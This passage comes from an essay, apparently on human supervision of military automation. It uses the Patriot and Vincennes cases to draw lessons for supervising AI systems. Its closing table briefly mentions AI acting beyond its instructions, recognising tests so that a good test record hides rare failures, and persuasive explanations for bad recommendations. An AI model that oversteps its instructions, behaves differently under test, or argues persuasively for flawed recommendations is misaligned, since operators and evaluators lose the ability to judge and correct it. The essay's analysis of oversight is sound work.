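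Hawley blames the Army for three failures with Patriot: it trusted the system naively, did not prepare crews to oversee automatic operation, and refused to accept that supervising a machine is a different job from running one. An army could repeat all three with a language model, because none of them depends on whether people wrote the system's rules or software learned them. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, adds that training cannot make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing. That was true on the *Vincennes* and would be true of an AI system that showed a commander only its conclusion.

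AI may make the first failure more likely. Patriot put a symbol on a screen, whereas a language model can give a fluent reason for every recommendation, including the bad ones. But software could also ease the boredom of the job, for instance by running realistic drills during quiet hours. It might also brief the crew on any track that did not fit its label. Whether armed forces would pay for such uses depends on their budgets and priorities, which is where Hawley expected the difficulty to lie.

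| Feature | Older systems | AI | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | People wrote the rules | Software learned from data and can weigh more clues | Both fail in cases that nobody prepared for |
| Range of work | One job | Many jobs, often with one model | Limit how far a single mistake can spread |
| Pressure to delegate | Seconds before a missile lands | More plans, and perhaps better ones | The case for automatic fire applies to missile defence but not to planning |
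| Going back | Change a setting | Rebuild skills over years | Practise without the machine before it fails |
| Faults | Investigators could usually find a cause | Often no known cause, but investigators can rerun events | Keep full records of what people and machines saw |
| Human backstop | Separate sensors that officers could consult | One combined estimate, or a list of disagreements | Keep raw data within the officer's reach |
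| Goals | None | Completes tasks, sometimes beyond its instructions | Very little |
| Testing | Few trials, some of them predictable | Many cheap trials, which models may recognise | A good test record can hide a rare failure |
| People | Misplaced trust, boredom, short training | The same, with more persuasive explanations | Nearly everything |
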